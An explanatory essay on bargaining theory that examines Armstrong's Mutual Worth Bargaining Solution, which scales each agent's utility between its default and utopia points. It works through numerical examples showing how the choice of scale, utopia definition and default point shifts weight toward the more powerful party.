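# Scaling utilities between agents by default and utopia points, and how the scale weights a bargain by power

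## Why two utility functions cannot simply be added

Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies how agents with different aims can agree on a joint plan. One simple method is to add up the agents' utilities, the numbers that represent each agent's preferences, and choose the plan with the largest total. But the agents must first put their utilities on a common scale, and utility theory does not supply one.

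One method sets each agent's utility to zero at the default point, where they make no deal, and to one at the agent's utopia point, which is what it would get if it also controlled the other's decisions. The agents then choose the outcome with the largest sum of these scaled utilities. Stuart Armstrong (2013) proposed this in *Gains from trade* as the Mutual Worth Bargaining Solution, and economists study a close relative called the relative utilitarian bargaining solution. This scaling gives a lot of weight to an agent that stands to gain little from its partner, so the method tends to favour the more powerful party.

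### What a utility function leaves open

Utility numbers come from choices between lotteries. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates this with fruit. Ann likes bananas most and coconuts least, with strawberries somewhere in between. We give the banana a utility of 1 and the coconut a utility of 0. We then offer Ann a choice between a certain strawberry and a gamble that yields a banana with probability *s* and a coconut otherwise, and vary *s* until she is indifferent. That *s* is her utility for the strawberry. The strawberry lies halfway between the other two for her if *s* is 0.5, and close to the coconut if *s* is 0.1.

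John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that a construction of this kind works for any agent whose preferences satisfy a few axioms. A common version has four axioms. The agent can compare any two prospects (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C (transitivity). Mixing the same third prospect into two others does not change which of them it prefers (independence). No outcome is so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, determines the agent's choice (continuity). For such an agent, the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher average.

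The choice of bananas and coconuts as endpoints, with values of 0 and 1, was arbitrary. Other choices give Ann different numbers, but the new numbers always equal the old ones times a positive number plus a constant. For example, if the coconut is assigned 20 and the banana 120, the strawberry's value changes from 0.5 to 70. The strawberry is still halfway between them, and Ann's preferences between lotteries are unchanged. We can therefore choose the zero and unit of a utility function freely, and an observer could not tell from Ann's choices between lotteries which version is hers.

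Multiplying an agent's utilities by a positive number doesn't change its preferences, so the scale doesn't matter when Alice decides alone, but it can change which outcome has the larger sum when her utilities are added to Bob's. Suppose Alice and Bob must choose between outcome X, with utility 3 for Alice and 1 for Bob, and outcome Y, with utility 1 for Alice and 2 for Bob. The sums are 4 for X and 3 for Y. If Bob's utilities are multiplied by 10, his preferences stay the same, but the sums become 13 for X and 21 for Y. Y has the larger sum whenever the multiplier is greater than 2.

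Adding a constant to Bob's numbers does not change which sum is larger, because it raises both equally. The difficulty is in choosing the unit, which determines how large a change in Bob's utility should count as much as a change of 1 in Alice's. The zero still matters in Armstrong's method, because his unit is the distance from the zero to the utopia point. An agent's weight is the number that multiplies its utility in the sum.

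### The bargaining problem

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) uses the standard setup, which has a set of players, the actions and utility function of each player, and a default point, which economists call the disagreement point. With two players, every combination of actions yields a pair of utilities, which can be plotted as a point in the plane. The feasible set is all the points the players can reach together. The frontier is the set of feasible points from which no player can gain unless another loses.

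If Alice and Bob can reach two points, and can toss a coin that both of them see, they can also reach every point on the straight line between the two. This is because the utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. Lotteries therefore make the feasible set convex, with no dents or holes. Treutlein lets each player randomise separately, which guarantees convexity only in special cases, such as when each person's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) also covers problems without lotteries, such as dividing a few indivisible items between people who may not draw lots.

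Treutlein's example, adapted from a later case of Armstrong's, has all of these parts. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend on Alice's aims or on Bob's. Every unit spent on Alice's aims adds 1 to her utility. Spending on Bob's aims has diminishing returns, and a player who spends *s* units on them adds √(2*s*) to Bob's utility. If each player spends only on their own aims, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. This default point is not on the frontier, because both do better if each spends 2 units on Bob's aims and the rest on Alice's. Alice then gets 11 and Bob gets 4.

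They could also agree on many other frontier points, and the weights determine which one they choose. Suppose both players maximise Alice's utility plus *w* times Bob's. Each of them then spends *w*²/2 units on Bob, so Alice ends with 15 − *w*² and Bob with 2*w*. This holds up to a *w* of about 3.16, where Bob's 5 units run out.

| Weight on Bob's utility | Units that each player spends on Bob | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
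|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | Alice 0, Bob 5 | 10 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 14 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 6 |

A weight of 1, which adds the two functions as written, leaves Bob worse off than no deal, and a weight of 3 leaves Alice worse off than no deal. Both players gain only if the weight is between about 1.58 and 2.24. These figures have meaning only relative to the scale on which Bob's utility function happens to be written. If all his utilities had been written twice as large, simple addition would have led to the row with 11 for Alice and 4 for Bob.

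Adding utilities can also fail when the players use different weights. Suppose that Alice acts on a weight of 1 and Bob on a weight of 3. Alice spends 0.5 units on Bob and Bob spends 4.5 on himself, so Alice gets 10 and Bob gets 4. A common weight of 2 would have given Bob the same 4 and Alice 11. Treutlein proves more generally that if the players maximise differently weighted sums, some other outcome is better for at least one of them and worse for nobody. The proof assumes that the feasible set has a smooth boundary and, again, that the players' actions contribute separately. Agents who want to cooperate by adding utilities therefore need to use the same scale.

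### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

The best-known argument for adding utilities is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. He opens his 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, by observing that the older idea of social welfare, as a sum of utilities that one can measure and compare by intuition, had not survived criticism from economists in Vilfredo Pareto's school. Harsanyi derived a sum from much weaker assumptions.

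Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give a precise modern statement. Suppose that every person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the expected utility axioms, and that the preferences of an observer who judges on behalf of the group satisfy them too. Suppose also that the observer respects unanimity: if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the observer, and if someone strictly prefers it as well, so does the observer. Then the observer's utility has the form

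*u*₀ = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ + *c*,

where *c* is a constant and one can choose all the weights to be positive. They are unique if, for each person, there are two lotteries between which that person is not indifferent and everybody else is. Harsanyi himself assumed only that the observer is indifferent whenever everyone is. Mongin (1994) states the theorem in that form, which yields the same formula but does not guarantee positive weights.

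For two people one can see where the sum comes from, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk go through it with Ann and Bob, who both like bananas most and coconuts least. Ann's utility for an apple is *a*, and Bob's for a strawberry is *s*. On the observer's scale, coconuts for both count as 0 and bananas for both count as 1. Let *x* be the observer's utility when Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry. Now compare two coin tosses:

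- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts.
- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

In either toss, Ann has a 50 percent chance of an apple and Bob has a 50 percent chance of a strawberry. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so the observer must be too. The toss that ends in fruit for both or coconuts for both is worth *x*/2. To value the other toss, let *w* be the observer's utility when Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut, and *v* the observer's utility when Bob gets the banana and Ann the coconut. When Bob gets a coconut regardless, the observer must follow Ann's preferences, so an apple for Ann is worth *aw*. Likewise, a strawberry for Bob is worth *sv*. The other toss is therefore worth (*aw* + *sv*)/2. Since the observer values the two tosses equally, *x* = *aw* + *sv*.

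Replacing the apple and the strawberry with bananas gives *w* + *v* = 1 by the same reasoning. The assumptions thus settle everything except how that 1 is divided between *w* and *v*, that is, how good it is for Ann to have the banana when Bob has the coconut. Insisting on an unweighted sum does not help the observer choose the division, because any weighted sum can be turned into an unweighted one by changing the units of Ann's and Bob's scales. Karni and Weymark make the same point by noting that the weights depend on which version of each utility function one uses, so the choice of version needs its own argument.

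In a bargaining problem with a convex feasible set, every point on the frontier maximises some weighted sum of the two agents' utilities, with neither weight negative. The weights come from the slope of a straight line that touches the set at that point and has the whole set on one side, so no observer has to choose them. Conversely, if both weights are positive, any feasible point that maximises the weighted sum lies on the frontier. The first claim requires convexity. If the only feasible points were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), then (0.4, 0.4) would be on the frontier, but no pair of weights would select it. If the agents could also toss a coin between the two extremes, they could reach (0.5, 0.5), and (0.4, 0.4) would no longer be on the frontier.

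With lotteries, choosing a compromise is nearly the same as choosing weights. The exceptions are corners of the frontier, where a range of weights leads to one point, and straight stretches, where one pair of weights fits every point and the agents need another way to choose among them.

Treutlein concludes that maximising a weighted sum does not in itself make a solution good. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, which economists define in other ways, also maximise some weighted sum. He would rather choose the outcome directly and derive the weights from it, because fixing the scale first can lead to a deal that one party would refuse. In one of his examples, the agents scale their utility functions by variance. Over four outcomes, one player has utilities of 0, −3, −1 and −4 and the other has 0, −1, 3 and 2. The variances are equal, so both functions are scaled by the same factor,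 and the outcome with −1 and 3 has the largest sum. The player who gets −1 would have had 0 without a deal. The example counts against scales that ignore the default, but it does not by itself show whether a scale that starts from the default is safer.

### Where the proposal came from

Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford. He recalls that, about a year before his post, people there were looking for a single way to resolve negotiations or merge competing moral theories. They became fairly sure that they should weight the utility functions and maximise the sum, but every way of weighting had problems. The one with the most good properties was, in his words, "a very silly one", which sets an agent's best attainable utility to 1 and its worst to 0.

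The project had not dealt with power. Armstrong imagines a meeting between the New Republic, a civilisation that spans a galaxy, and a slug that possibly owns one leaf. If someone scales their utilities in the abstract, a sizeable part of the galaxy's production goes to satisfying the slug. His main objection is that the powerful party would not accept this. He also notes that the New Republic is itself a merger of countless individual preferences, so giving the two equal weight makes no sense. These objections are separate, since a populous but helpless nation would have a claim to extra weight because of its numbers but not its power. The method he went on to propose accounts only for power.

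Armstrong bases the proposal on the argument that a party to a trade is really offering influence over its own decisions, since an agent that takes on part of another's utility function will decide differently. The natural unit of utility for each agent is then the value to it of complete control over the other's decisions.

The parts of Armstrong's rule are older than his post. In 1951 Howard Raiffa proposed a bargaining solution that works from the default point and the best that each party could get, though it lacked a set of axioms until *Axiomatic Characterizations of the Raiffa and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions* provided two. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) showed that four axioms single out one solution for two parties. This solution differs from Nash's and, like Raiffa's, measures each party's gain against the best that party could get.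 Peitler traces work on the relative utilitarian solution, which adds the scaled gains, to a 1982 paper by Cao, with full characterisations by Pivato in 2009 and Baris in 2018. Armstrong compares his rule with those of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky but does not mention the relative utilitarian work. His main addition was to interpret the unit as the worth of another agent's decisions, which links it to power.

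These writers use scales to answer different questions. Armstrong asks what the parties would accept, and he puts the word "fair" in quotation marks when he discusses the slug. Peitler asks what is fair, with an arbitrator in mind, and takes fairness to mean equal consideration for every agent, which need not produce equal results. Karni and Weymark ask whose welfare changes more. They scale each person's utility from 0 at the worst outcome to 1 at the best, much like the weighting that Armstrong found silly, and they acknowledge that this is a normative judgement that treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being. In the slug's case, a second leaf might increase the slug's welfare more than losing a leaf would reduce the New Republic's. An arbitrator might think that a good reason to give the slug the leaf, but the New Republic could still refuse to sign.

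## How to set the scale from the default and utopia points

Armstrong's method takes the weights from two outcomes for each agent, the default point and the utopia point. Suppose that Ana and Ben can each work alone or can follow one of four joint plans, with these utilities:

| Outcome | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 10 | 100 |
| Plan 1 | 50 | 88 |
| Plan 2 | 30 | 105 |
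| Plan 3 | 18 | 109 |
| Plan 4 | 6 | 110 |

Plan 1 is very good for Ana and bad for Ben. Plan 4 is Ben's favourite and leaves Ana slightly worse off than working alone. Both prefer Plans 2 and 3 to working alone, but between those two Ana prefers Plan 2 and Ben prefers Plan 3. Ben's numbers are larger than Ana's throughout, but this has no significance because the zero and unit of each column are arbitrary.

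### The procedure

1. List the joint plans. The list has to include plans that only one agent would want, because an agent that controlled the other's decisions could pick any of them.
2. Find each agent's utility at the default point. Here we simply assume that Ana and Ben work alone if they make no deal, which gives 10 for Ana and 100 for Ben.
3. Find each agent's utility at its utopia point, which is the highest number in its column. Ana gets 50 in Plan 1, and Ben gets 110 in Plan 4.
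4. Subtract the default from the utopia to get each agent's gap. Ana's gap is 40 and Ben's is 10.
5. For every plan, take each agent's gain over the default and divide it by that agent's gap. The result is the agent's scaled gain.
6. Add the scaled gains and choose the plan with the largest sum.

| Outcome | Ana's scaled gain | Ben's scaled gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan 1 | 1 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
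| Plan 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Plan 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Plan 4 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Plan 3 has the largest sum, so Ana and Ben carry out Plan 3.

In symbols, let *u*ᵢ(*x*) be agent *i*'s utility from plan *x*, *d*ᵢ its utility at the default point and *m*ᵢ its utility at its utopia point. The mutual worth solution is the plan with the largest value of

*S*(*x*) = (*u*₁(*x*) − *d*₁)/(*m*₁ − *d*₁) + (*u*₂(*x*) − *d*₂)/(*m*₂ − *d*₂),

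with one more term of the same form for every further agent. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, uses the same formula for the economists' rule, although he defines *m*ᵢ differently and considers only plans that leave nobody below the default.

No scaled gain can exceed 1, since no plan is better for an agent than its utopia. There is no lower limit. Ben's −1.2 in Plan 1 means that he would lose more than he could gain from any plan. The winning sum cannot be negative, because the agents can always choose the default, which has a sum of 0.

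A scaled gain is also a probability. Ben's 0.9 for Plan 3 means that he is indifferent between Plan 3 and a gamble with a 90 percent chance of Plan 4 and a 10 percent chance of working alone. The agents can therefore find their scaled gains by asking about gambles, as with Ann and the strawberry, without first writing down another utility function. For a plan that is worse than the default, the gamble has to include that plan, and the agent compares the gamble with the default. Ben is indifferent between working alone and a gamble with a 6/11 chance of Plan 4 and a 5/11 chance of Plan 1, so Plan 1 must have a scaled gain of −1.2 for the gamble's expected value to be 0.

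Peitler builds a bargaining protocol on this fact. Each player proposes a plan and a probability for every player. When two proposals compete, a player who rejects the plan under consideration has the stated probability of getting to choose any alternative, and otherwise gets the default. The probability is thus a claim about the size of that player's scaled gain, and the player will reject the plan if the claim is too high.

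The plans can also form a continuous range. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) describes a country that wants to join the European Union and negotiates over the tariff *t*, between 0 and 1, that it will charge on imports from the Union in the meantime. In one scenario, no deal is worth 0 to both sides, the Union's utility is 1 − *t* and the country's is √*t*. The gap between default and utopia is 1 for each side, so the sum of scaled gains is 1 − *t* + √*t*, which is largest at a tariff of 1/4.

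In another scenario the country's utility is *t*. The sum is then 1 at every tariff, so the procedure does not select one. Pivato avoids such ties by assuming that the feasible set is strictly convex, which means its boundary has no straight segments. Peitler counts all the tied plans as solutions and leaves the choice among them to a secondary rule, such as a coin toss.

### From gaps to weights

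Subtracting the defaults lowers every plan's sum by the same amount, so Ana and Ben can skip that step and compare plans by Ana's utility divided by 40 plus Ben's divided by 10. Multiplying by 40 gives Ana's utility plus 4 times Ben's, which is 410 for Alone, 402 for Plan 1, 450 for Plan 2, 454 for Plan 3 and 446 for Plan 4. The default therefore affects the choice in the mutual worth solution only through the gaps.

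Ben's weight is 4 times Ana's because his gap is a quarter of hers. How much this matters depends on the trade-offs between neighbouring plans:

- Moving from Plan 1 to Plan 2 costs Ana 20 and gains Ben 17. It raises the sum if Ben's weight is more than 20/17 of Ana's, or about 1.18.
- Moving from Plan 2 to Plan 3 costs Ana 12 and gains Ben 4. It raises the sum if Ben's weight is more than 3 times Ana's.
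- Moving from Plan 3 to Plan 4 costs Ana another 12 and gains Ben only 1. It raises the sum if Ben's weight is more than 12 times Ana's.

| Ben's weight divided by Ana's | Plan with the largest sum |
|---|---|
| Below 20/17 | Plan 1 |
| Between 20/17 and 3 | Plan 2 |
| Between 3 and 12 | Plan 3 |
| Above 12 | Plan 4 |

If the ratio is exactly on a threshold, the plans on either side of it tie.

Ana and Ben do not need precise figures for their utopia points, because Plan 3 wins over a wide range. If Ben's gap is 10, Plan 3 wins for any gap of Ana's between 30 and 120. But near a threshold, a small error can have a large effect. Ana gets 30 at a ratio of 2.9 but only 18 at a ratio of 3.1.

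Allowing lotteries does not change the mutual worth solution here. The sum for a lottery is the average of the sums for the plans in it, so no lottery can have a larger sum than its best plan. A lottery also cannot give an agent more than that agent's favourite plan does, so the utopia points and the weights stay the same.

### Why the choice of zero and unit drops out

Suppose we rewrite an agent's utility function by multiplying it by a positive number *a* and adding a constant *b*. The gain over the default becomes

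(*a* × *u*(*x*) + *b*) − (*a* × *d* + *b*) = *a* × (*u*(*x*) − *d*).

The constant cancels when we subtract the default utility, so the gain and the gap both become *a* times as large. Dividing the gain by the gap then cancels *a*, so the scaled gains and the winning plan stay the same.

For example, if we multiply Ben's utilities by 10 and subtract 1,000, they become 0 for Alone, −120 for Plan 1, 50 for Plan 2, 90 for Plan 3 and 100 for Plan 4. His gap is now 100, so his scaled gain in Plan 3 is 90/100, which is still 0.9. Adding the unscaled utilities would select Plan 1 with Ben's original numbers but Plan 3 with his new ones.

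As Treutlein notes, subtracting the default removes the arbitrary constant from an agent's utilities, but the utilities can still be multiplied by any positive number. Dividing by the gap between the default and utopia points removes that freedom too.

Pivato calls the property rescaling invariance and describes it as a weak protection against manipulation. If the agents added up their declared utilities without scaling them, Ben could get the plan he wanted by declaring the same preferences in larger numbers. Scaling the gains prevents this, but Ben could still benefit from misstating the preferences themselves. If he claimed that Plans 2 and 3 were hardly better for him than working alone, Plan 4 would have the largest sum.

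By convention, we count moving Ana from her default to her utopia as much as moving Ben from his default to his. We chose this convention without finding out how a unit of Ana's utility compares with a unit of Ben's. Its answer doesn't depend on how we write the utility functions, but the same is true of many other conventions. For example, we could divide each agent's utilities by the distance from its worst outcome to its best, or by their standard deviation over the listed plans.

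### Full control or an acceptable deal

So far, an agent's utopia point has been its best outcome on the whole list, following Armstrong's definition in *Gains from trade*. If Ana controlled Ben's decisions, she would choose Plan 1, even though Ben would get 88 instead of 100.

Economists usually use the restricted utopia point, an agent's best outcome among those that leave nobody below the default. If Ana and Ben cannot use lotteries, only Alone, Plan 2 and Plan 3 qualify. Ana's restricted utopia is then 30, in Plan 2, and Ben's is 109, in Plan 3, so the gaps from their defaults are 20 for Ana and 9 for Ben.

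Both can do a little better with lotteries. Ana's best acceptable deal is a lottery with a 5/17 chance of Plan 1 and a 12/17 chance of Plan 2. It gives Ben an expected utility of exactly 100, the same as his default, and gives Ana about 35.9. Ben's best acceptable deal is a lottery with a 1/3 chance of Plan 3 and a 2/3 chance of Plan 4. It gives Ana exactly 10, the same as her default, and gives Ben about 109.7. The gap between the default and the best acceptable deal is therefore about 25.9 for Ana and 9.67 for Ben.

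| Utopia point | Ana's gap | Ben's gap | Ben's weight divided by Ana's | Chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | 40 | 10 | 4 | Plan 3 |
| Restricted, with lotteries | 25.9 | 9.67 | 2.7 | Plan 2 |
| Restricted, without lotteries | 20 | 9 | 2.2 | Plan 2 |

With restricted utopia points and lotteries, Plan 2 has a sum of about 1.29 and Plan 3 has about 1.24. The restriction reduces Ana's gap much more than Ben's, because her favourite plan leaves Ben 12 worse off, while his leaves her only 4 worse off. A smaller gap means a larger weight, so Ana does better.

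Not all writers define the utopia point the same way. Armstrong says his utopia points are the same as those of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. But Kıbrıs defines that solution using each agent's "aspiration payoff", the most the agent can get in an agreement that leaves nobody below the default. The two definitions match only if nobody's favourite outcome pushes anyone else below the default. They match in the tariff negotiation, because both sides prefer every possible tariff to no deal.

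Pivato also uses the restricted point, although he calls it the agent's "dictatorship utility level". The name is misleading, since a real dictator would not need to keep everyone else at or above the default. Pivato restricts the plans because each agent can refuse to sign. Peitler gets the same restriction by including only outcomes at or above the default in the bargaining problem. An agent's utopia is then its best outcome in the set.

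Peitler does not require lotteries, which raises the question of whether to remove plans that leave someone below the default before or after allowing lotteries. The lottery between Plan 1 and Plan 2 is acceptable to Ben before the draw, but if it lands on Plan 1 he ends up with 88, which is below his default. If we remove such plans first, this lottery is not available, and the gaps stay at 20 and 9. If we allow lotteries first, as Pivato does, the gaps are 25.9 and 9.67. Ana and Ben choose Plan 2 either way, but the order would matter in an example with a threshold of 2.5 instead of 3.

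Choosing the utopia point is separate from deciding which plans can be selected. In the discussion under his post, Armstrong mentions a variant that considers only plans that improve on the default for both agents. With the full-control scale, this variant still selects Plan 3 for Ana and Ben, since both gain from it. The switch from Plan 3 to Plan 2 is due entirely to the change of scale.

The restriction makes a larger difference in the example of Alice and Bob, who have 10 and 5 units of a resource. With full control, Alice could spend all 15 units on her aims, so her gap is 5. Bob could spend all 15 on his, which would give him √20 + √10, or about 7.63, so his gap is about 4.47. Bob's weight is therefore about 1.12 times Alice's. But both gain only if the ratio of his weight to hers is between about 1.58 and 2.24, so the mutual worth solution leaves Bob worse off than no deal. He gets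 about 2.24 instead of 3.16, while Alice gets 13.75 instead of 10. With restricted utopia points, the gaps are 2.5 and about 1.31, so the ratio is about 1.91 and both gain. Alice gets about 11.4 and Bob about 3.8.

With two agents and lotteries, a plan that leaves one agent below the default cannot have a sum above 1 on the restricted scale. To see why, suppose a plan gave Alice a scaled gain of 1.5 and Bob −0.2, for a sum of 1.3. Bob's restricted utopia gives him 1 and Alice at least 0. A lottery with a 5/6 chance of the plan and a 1/6 chance of Bob's restricted utopia would give Bob exactly 0 and Alice at least 1.25. But 1 is by definition the most Alice can get while Bob is at or above 0, so no such plan exists. The same argument works for any sum above 1. Since each restricted utopia has a sum of at least 1, some acceptable deal always has at least as high a sum as any plan that leaves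 one agent below the default.

This protection is a drawback if the scale is meant to reflect power. In Armstrong's example of the slug and the New Republic, suppose that the Republic owns a billion leaves and would give up to 1,000 of them for the slug's single leaf, and that each party's utility increases by 1 with every ordinary leaf it has. The Republic would gain 1,000 from full control over the slug, by taking its leaf, while the slug would gain a billion from full control over the Republic. A unit of the Republic's utility therefore has a million times the weight of a unit of the slug's.

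On the restricted scale, the Republic has to leave the slug with one leaf, so it gains 999. The slug can get at most 1,000 leaves in exchange for its own, so it also gains 999. The two therefore have equal weights, and the Republic's wealth has no effect on them. An agent's restricted gap measures how much it could gain from a voluntary deal, and in a simple exchange this can be the same for both sides even if one is far more powerful. Getting Armstrong's result for the slug requires Armstrong's definition of utopia, which brings the risk that someone loses from the deal.

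### Extreme outcomes that nobody would choose

On the full-control scale, Ana's weight depends entirely on Plan 1, which has the lowest sum of any outcome. If Plan 1 became impossible, Ana's best outcome would be Plan 2, and her gap would fall from 40 to 20. Ben's weight would then be only twice hers. Plan 2 would have a sum of 1.5 and Plan 3 a sum of 1.3, so Ana and Ben would switch to Plan 2. Losing her favourite plan would therefore raise what Ana gets from 18 to 30.

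The effect also works in the other direction. Suppose Ana and Ben discover a Plan 5, which gives Ana 210 and Ben 0. Its sum is −9, so they have no reason to carry it out. But it raises Ana's gap to 200, which makes Ben's weight 20 times hers. Plan 4 then has the highest sum, 0.98, against 0.94 for Plan 3. Ana ends up with 6, less than she would have had by working alone, because they discovered a plan that exploits Ben, even though neither of them will use it.

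By contrast, Ana and Ben could cross Plan 2 off the original list without changing the choice, since it is not the utopia point of either. The choice changes only if removing a plan moves a utopia point or the plan removed is the winner. Peitler makes this an axiom. It is a weaker version of one of Nash's axioms, which requires that removing any plan other than the winner leave the choice unchanged.

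Peitler defends the weaker version by arguing that we cannot compare Ana's and Ben's utilities directly, but we can compare how close each comes to the best possible outcome. If the best possible outcome changes, it is reasonable to judge the other plans differently. Armstrong gives another reason to disregard Nash's requirement. He says it matters only if the process that leads to the default also has this property, which he thinks is impossible, but he does not explain why.

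If the unit is meant to measure how much Ben's decisions are worth to Ana, then Plan 5 is relevant even though nobody would carry it out, because it shows that control over Ben is worth much more to her than it seemed from Plan 1. In that case, the unit depends on Plan 5 because of what Armstrong set out to measure. This dependence is harder to defend if the unit is meant to show what Ana could reasonably expect from a deal, because she could not expect Ben to accept an outcome of 0.

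Either way, the agents have to decide which plans belong on the list. In the tariff negotiation, Kıbrıs lists only tariffs, so the best outcome for the European Union is a tariff of zero. But Armstrong's definition, taken literally, would give the Union complete control over the country's decisions, so it could also take the country's tax revenue. Much larger stakes would then set the scale for a negotiation over tariffs. If the agents limit control to decisions about the matter at hand, they have to agree on which decisions those are. Each would want a narrow limit on its own utopia, since a smaller gap gives it more weight.

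The restricted scale only reduces the problem. Without lotteries, Plans 1 and 5 don't affect anyone's gap, because both leave Ben below the default. With lotteries they do, because a deal that Ben would accept can include a small chance of Plan 5. A 1/21 chance of Plan 5 and a 20/21 chance of Plan 2 gives Ben an expected utility of exactly 100 and Ana about 38.6. This lottery raises the ratio of the weights from 2.7 to 2.96, and Plan 2 still wins. If Plan 5 gave Ana 220 instead of 210, the ratio would pass 3 and Ana and Ben would switch to Plan 3.

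A scale could also use more information than the extremes. Both of these scales take one number for each agent from the far end of the list and ignore how utilities change in between. Treutlein, who discusses Armstrong's rule in an appendix, sees no disadvantage in choosing weights that depend on the entire frontier, as the weights implied by the Nash solution do.

### Zero gaps and unbounded gaps

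The formula divides by the gap, so it is undefined if an agent's gap is zero. On the full-control scale, the gap is zero if nothing the other agent could do would improve on the default. For example, if Armstrong's slug did not own its leaf, it would have nothing to offer the Republic, and the Republic's gap would be zero. Zero gaps are more common on the restricted scale. Suppose Ana could help Ben only by making herself worse off, and Ben could do nothing for her in return. Ben's gap is then zero on the restricted scale, though it is positive on the full-control scale.

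Economists generally exclude this case by assumption. Kıbrıs requires that some agreement makes every agent better off than the default does. Peitler requires only that each agent prefers some outcome to the default, which is enough to avoid dividing by zero.

Treutlein argues that little is lost by this, because an agent that cannot gain has no motive to take part, so the others can make a deal among themselves. He counts only agents who can gain without pushing anyone else below the default. He points out that some outcome makes all of these agents better off at once if the feasible set is convex.

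The condition that nobody falls below the default matters here, as an example with a gap of almost zero shows. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same default as before and two plans. The first gives Ana 50 and Ben 99.9, and the second gives Ana 12 and Ben 100.01. Ben's gap is 0.01, so his loss of 0.1 in the first plan counts as −10, and that plan's sum is −9. The second plan's sum is 1.05, so it is chosen, although it gives Ana 38 less than the first and leaves Ben only 0.01 above his default.

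Now suppose that the other plan gives Ben exactly 100. His gap is zero, and if we removed him from the sum, Ana would choose the plan that gives her 50. A change of 0.01 in Ben's utility would then take his weight from enormous to zero. If we instead let Ana choose her best plan among those that do not harm Ben, she gets 12, as before, and the sudden change disappears. This fix is consistent with the rest of the method, but it keeps the odd result that Ana must give up a large gain to spare Ben a tiny loss.

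An unbounded gap causes the opposite problem. If Ana wants as much of some resource as possible and there is no limit to how much she could have, she has no utopia point. If we set a limit and use the best outcome within it, then raising the limit widens Ana's gap and shrinks her weight towards zero. With Ben's gap at 10, Plan 4 wins whenever the limit on Ana's utility is above 130, because Ben's weight is then more than 12 times hers. Eventually, Ana's preferences would matter only when Ben was indifferent. Kıbrıs and Peitler both avoid this by assuming that the feasible set is bounded. They also assume that it is closed, so that an agent can reach its best outcome rather than only approach it.

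The restricted scale helps only in some cases. If Ben loses more and more as plans get better for Ana, the need to keep him at the default may limit what she can get. But if Ben's loss has a limit however much Ana gains, a lottery with a small chance of a huge gain for Ana can be acceptable to him, and her restricted gap is unbounded too.

If both agents' gaps are unbounded, the ratio of their weights depends on the limits we set. Doubling Ana's limit and leaving Ben's alone would roughly halve her weight relative to his. A shared limit on the resource can give a stable ratio. Suppose Ana and Ben each value every unit equally, and either could have the whole supply at its utopia point. As the supply grows, their defaults become negligible, and the scale comes close to counting one unit for Ana the same as one unit for Ben. They could have agreed to compare amounts of the resource this way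 without utopia points.

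## How to choose the default point

The default point affects Armstrong's solution only through the gaps. A better default narrows an agent's gap and so increases its weight, and a worse default does the opposite. Ana therefore gains if her prospects without a deal improve or if Ben's get worse, even though neither will work alone once they have agreed on a plan.

Ben's weight is 4 times Ana's, and Ana and Ben switch from Plan 3 to Plan 2 if that ratio falls below 3. This happens if Ana's default rises from 10 to more than 20, or if Ben's default falls from 100 to less than about 96.7. Either change raises what Ana gets from 18 to 30.

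An error in the default matters more when the agent has little to gain. If we set Ben's default 1 too low, his gap grows from 10 to 11 and he loses about 9 percent of his weight. If he had only 2 to gain, he would lose a third of his weight from the same error.

### What the parties would do alone

In *Gains from trade*, Armstrong assumes that a default exists and gives simple cases where it is obvious, such as two traders going home with the goods they brought, or two builders each building only for themselves. He gets a clear default for the slug and the New Republic by placing them at opposite ends of a regulated wormhole, through which they can trade only safe and simple goods. Even then, the parties have to agree on who owns what, and the slug has no documents showing that it owns its leaf.

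They also have to agree on when to set the default, as a reader's comment under the post shows. Suppose Alice owns 5.1 units of a resource and Carol owns 5, and each cares only about how many units she ends up with. Alice's gap between default and utopia is 5 and Carol's is 5.1, so a unit counts for slightly more in Alice's hands and the rule gives her everything. Now suppose someone offers them a gift before they bargain, with 1 unit for Alice and 1.2 for Carol. If Alice accepts, Carol becomes the richer of the two and the rule gives everything to her. Alice should therefore refuse a gift that benefits them both. The reader suggests setting the default before the offer arrives, because whether to accept it is one of Alice's decisions, and Carol would value control over that too.

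Going home doesn't fully define the default point if the parties still affect each other there. For example, two countries that fail to agree on fishing quotas still fish in the same sea. In such cases, we could use a Nash equilibrium of the game without a deal, which is a combination of actions where each party's action is its best response to what the others do. In the earlier example of Alice and Bob, who have 10 and 5 units to spend, this is the same as going home, because without a deal each does best by spending their units on their own aims, whatever the other does.

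An equilibrium makes a credible default because no party wants to do anything else if talks fail, but a game can have several equilibria. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose each gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. There are two equilibria without randomisation, one in which only the first driver goes straight and one in which only the second does.

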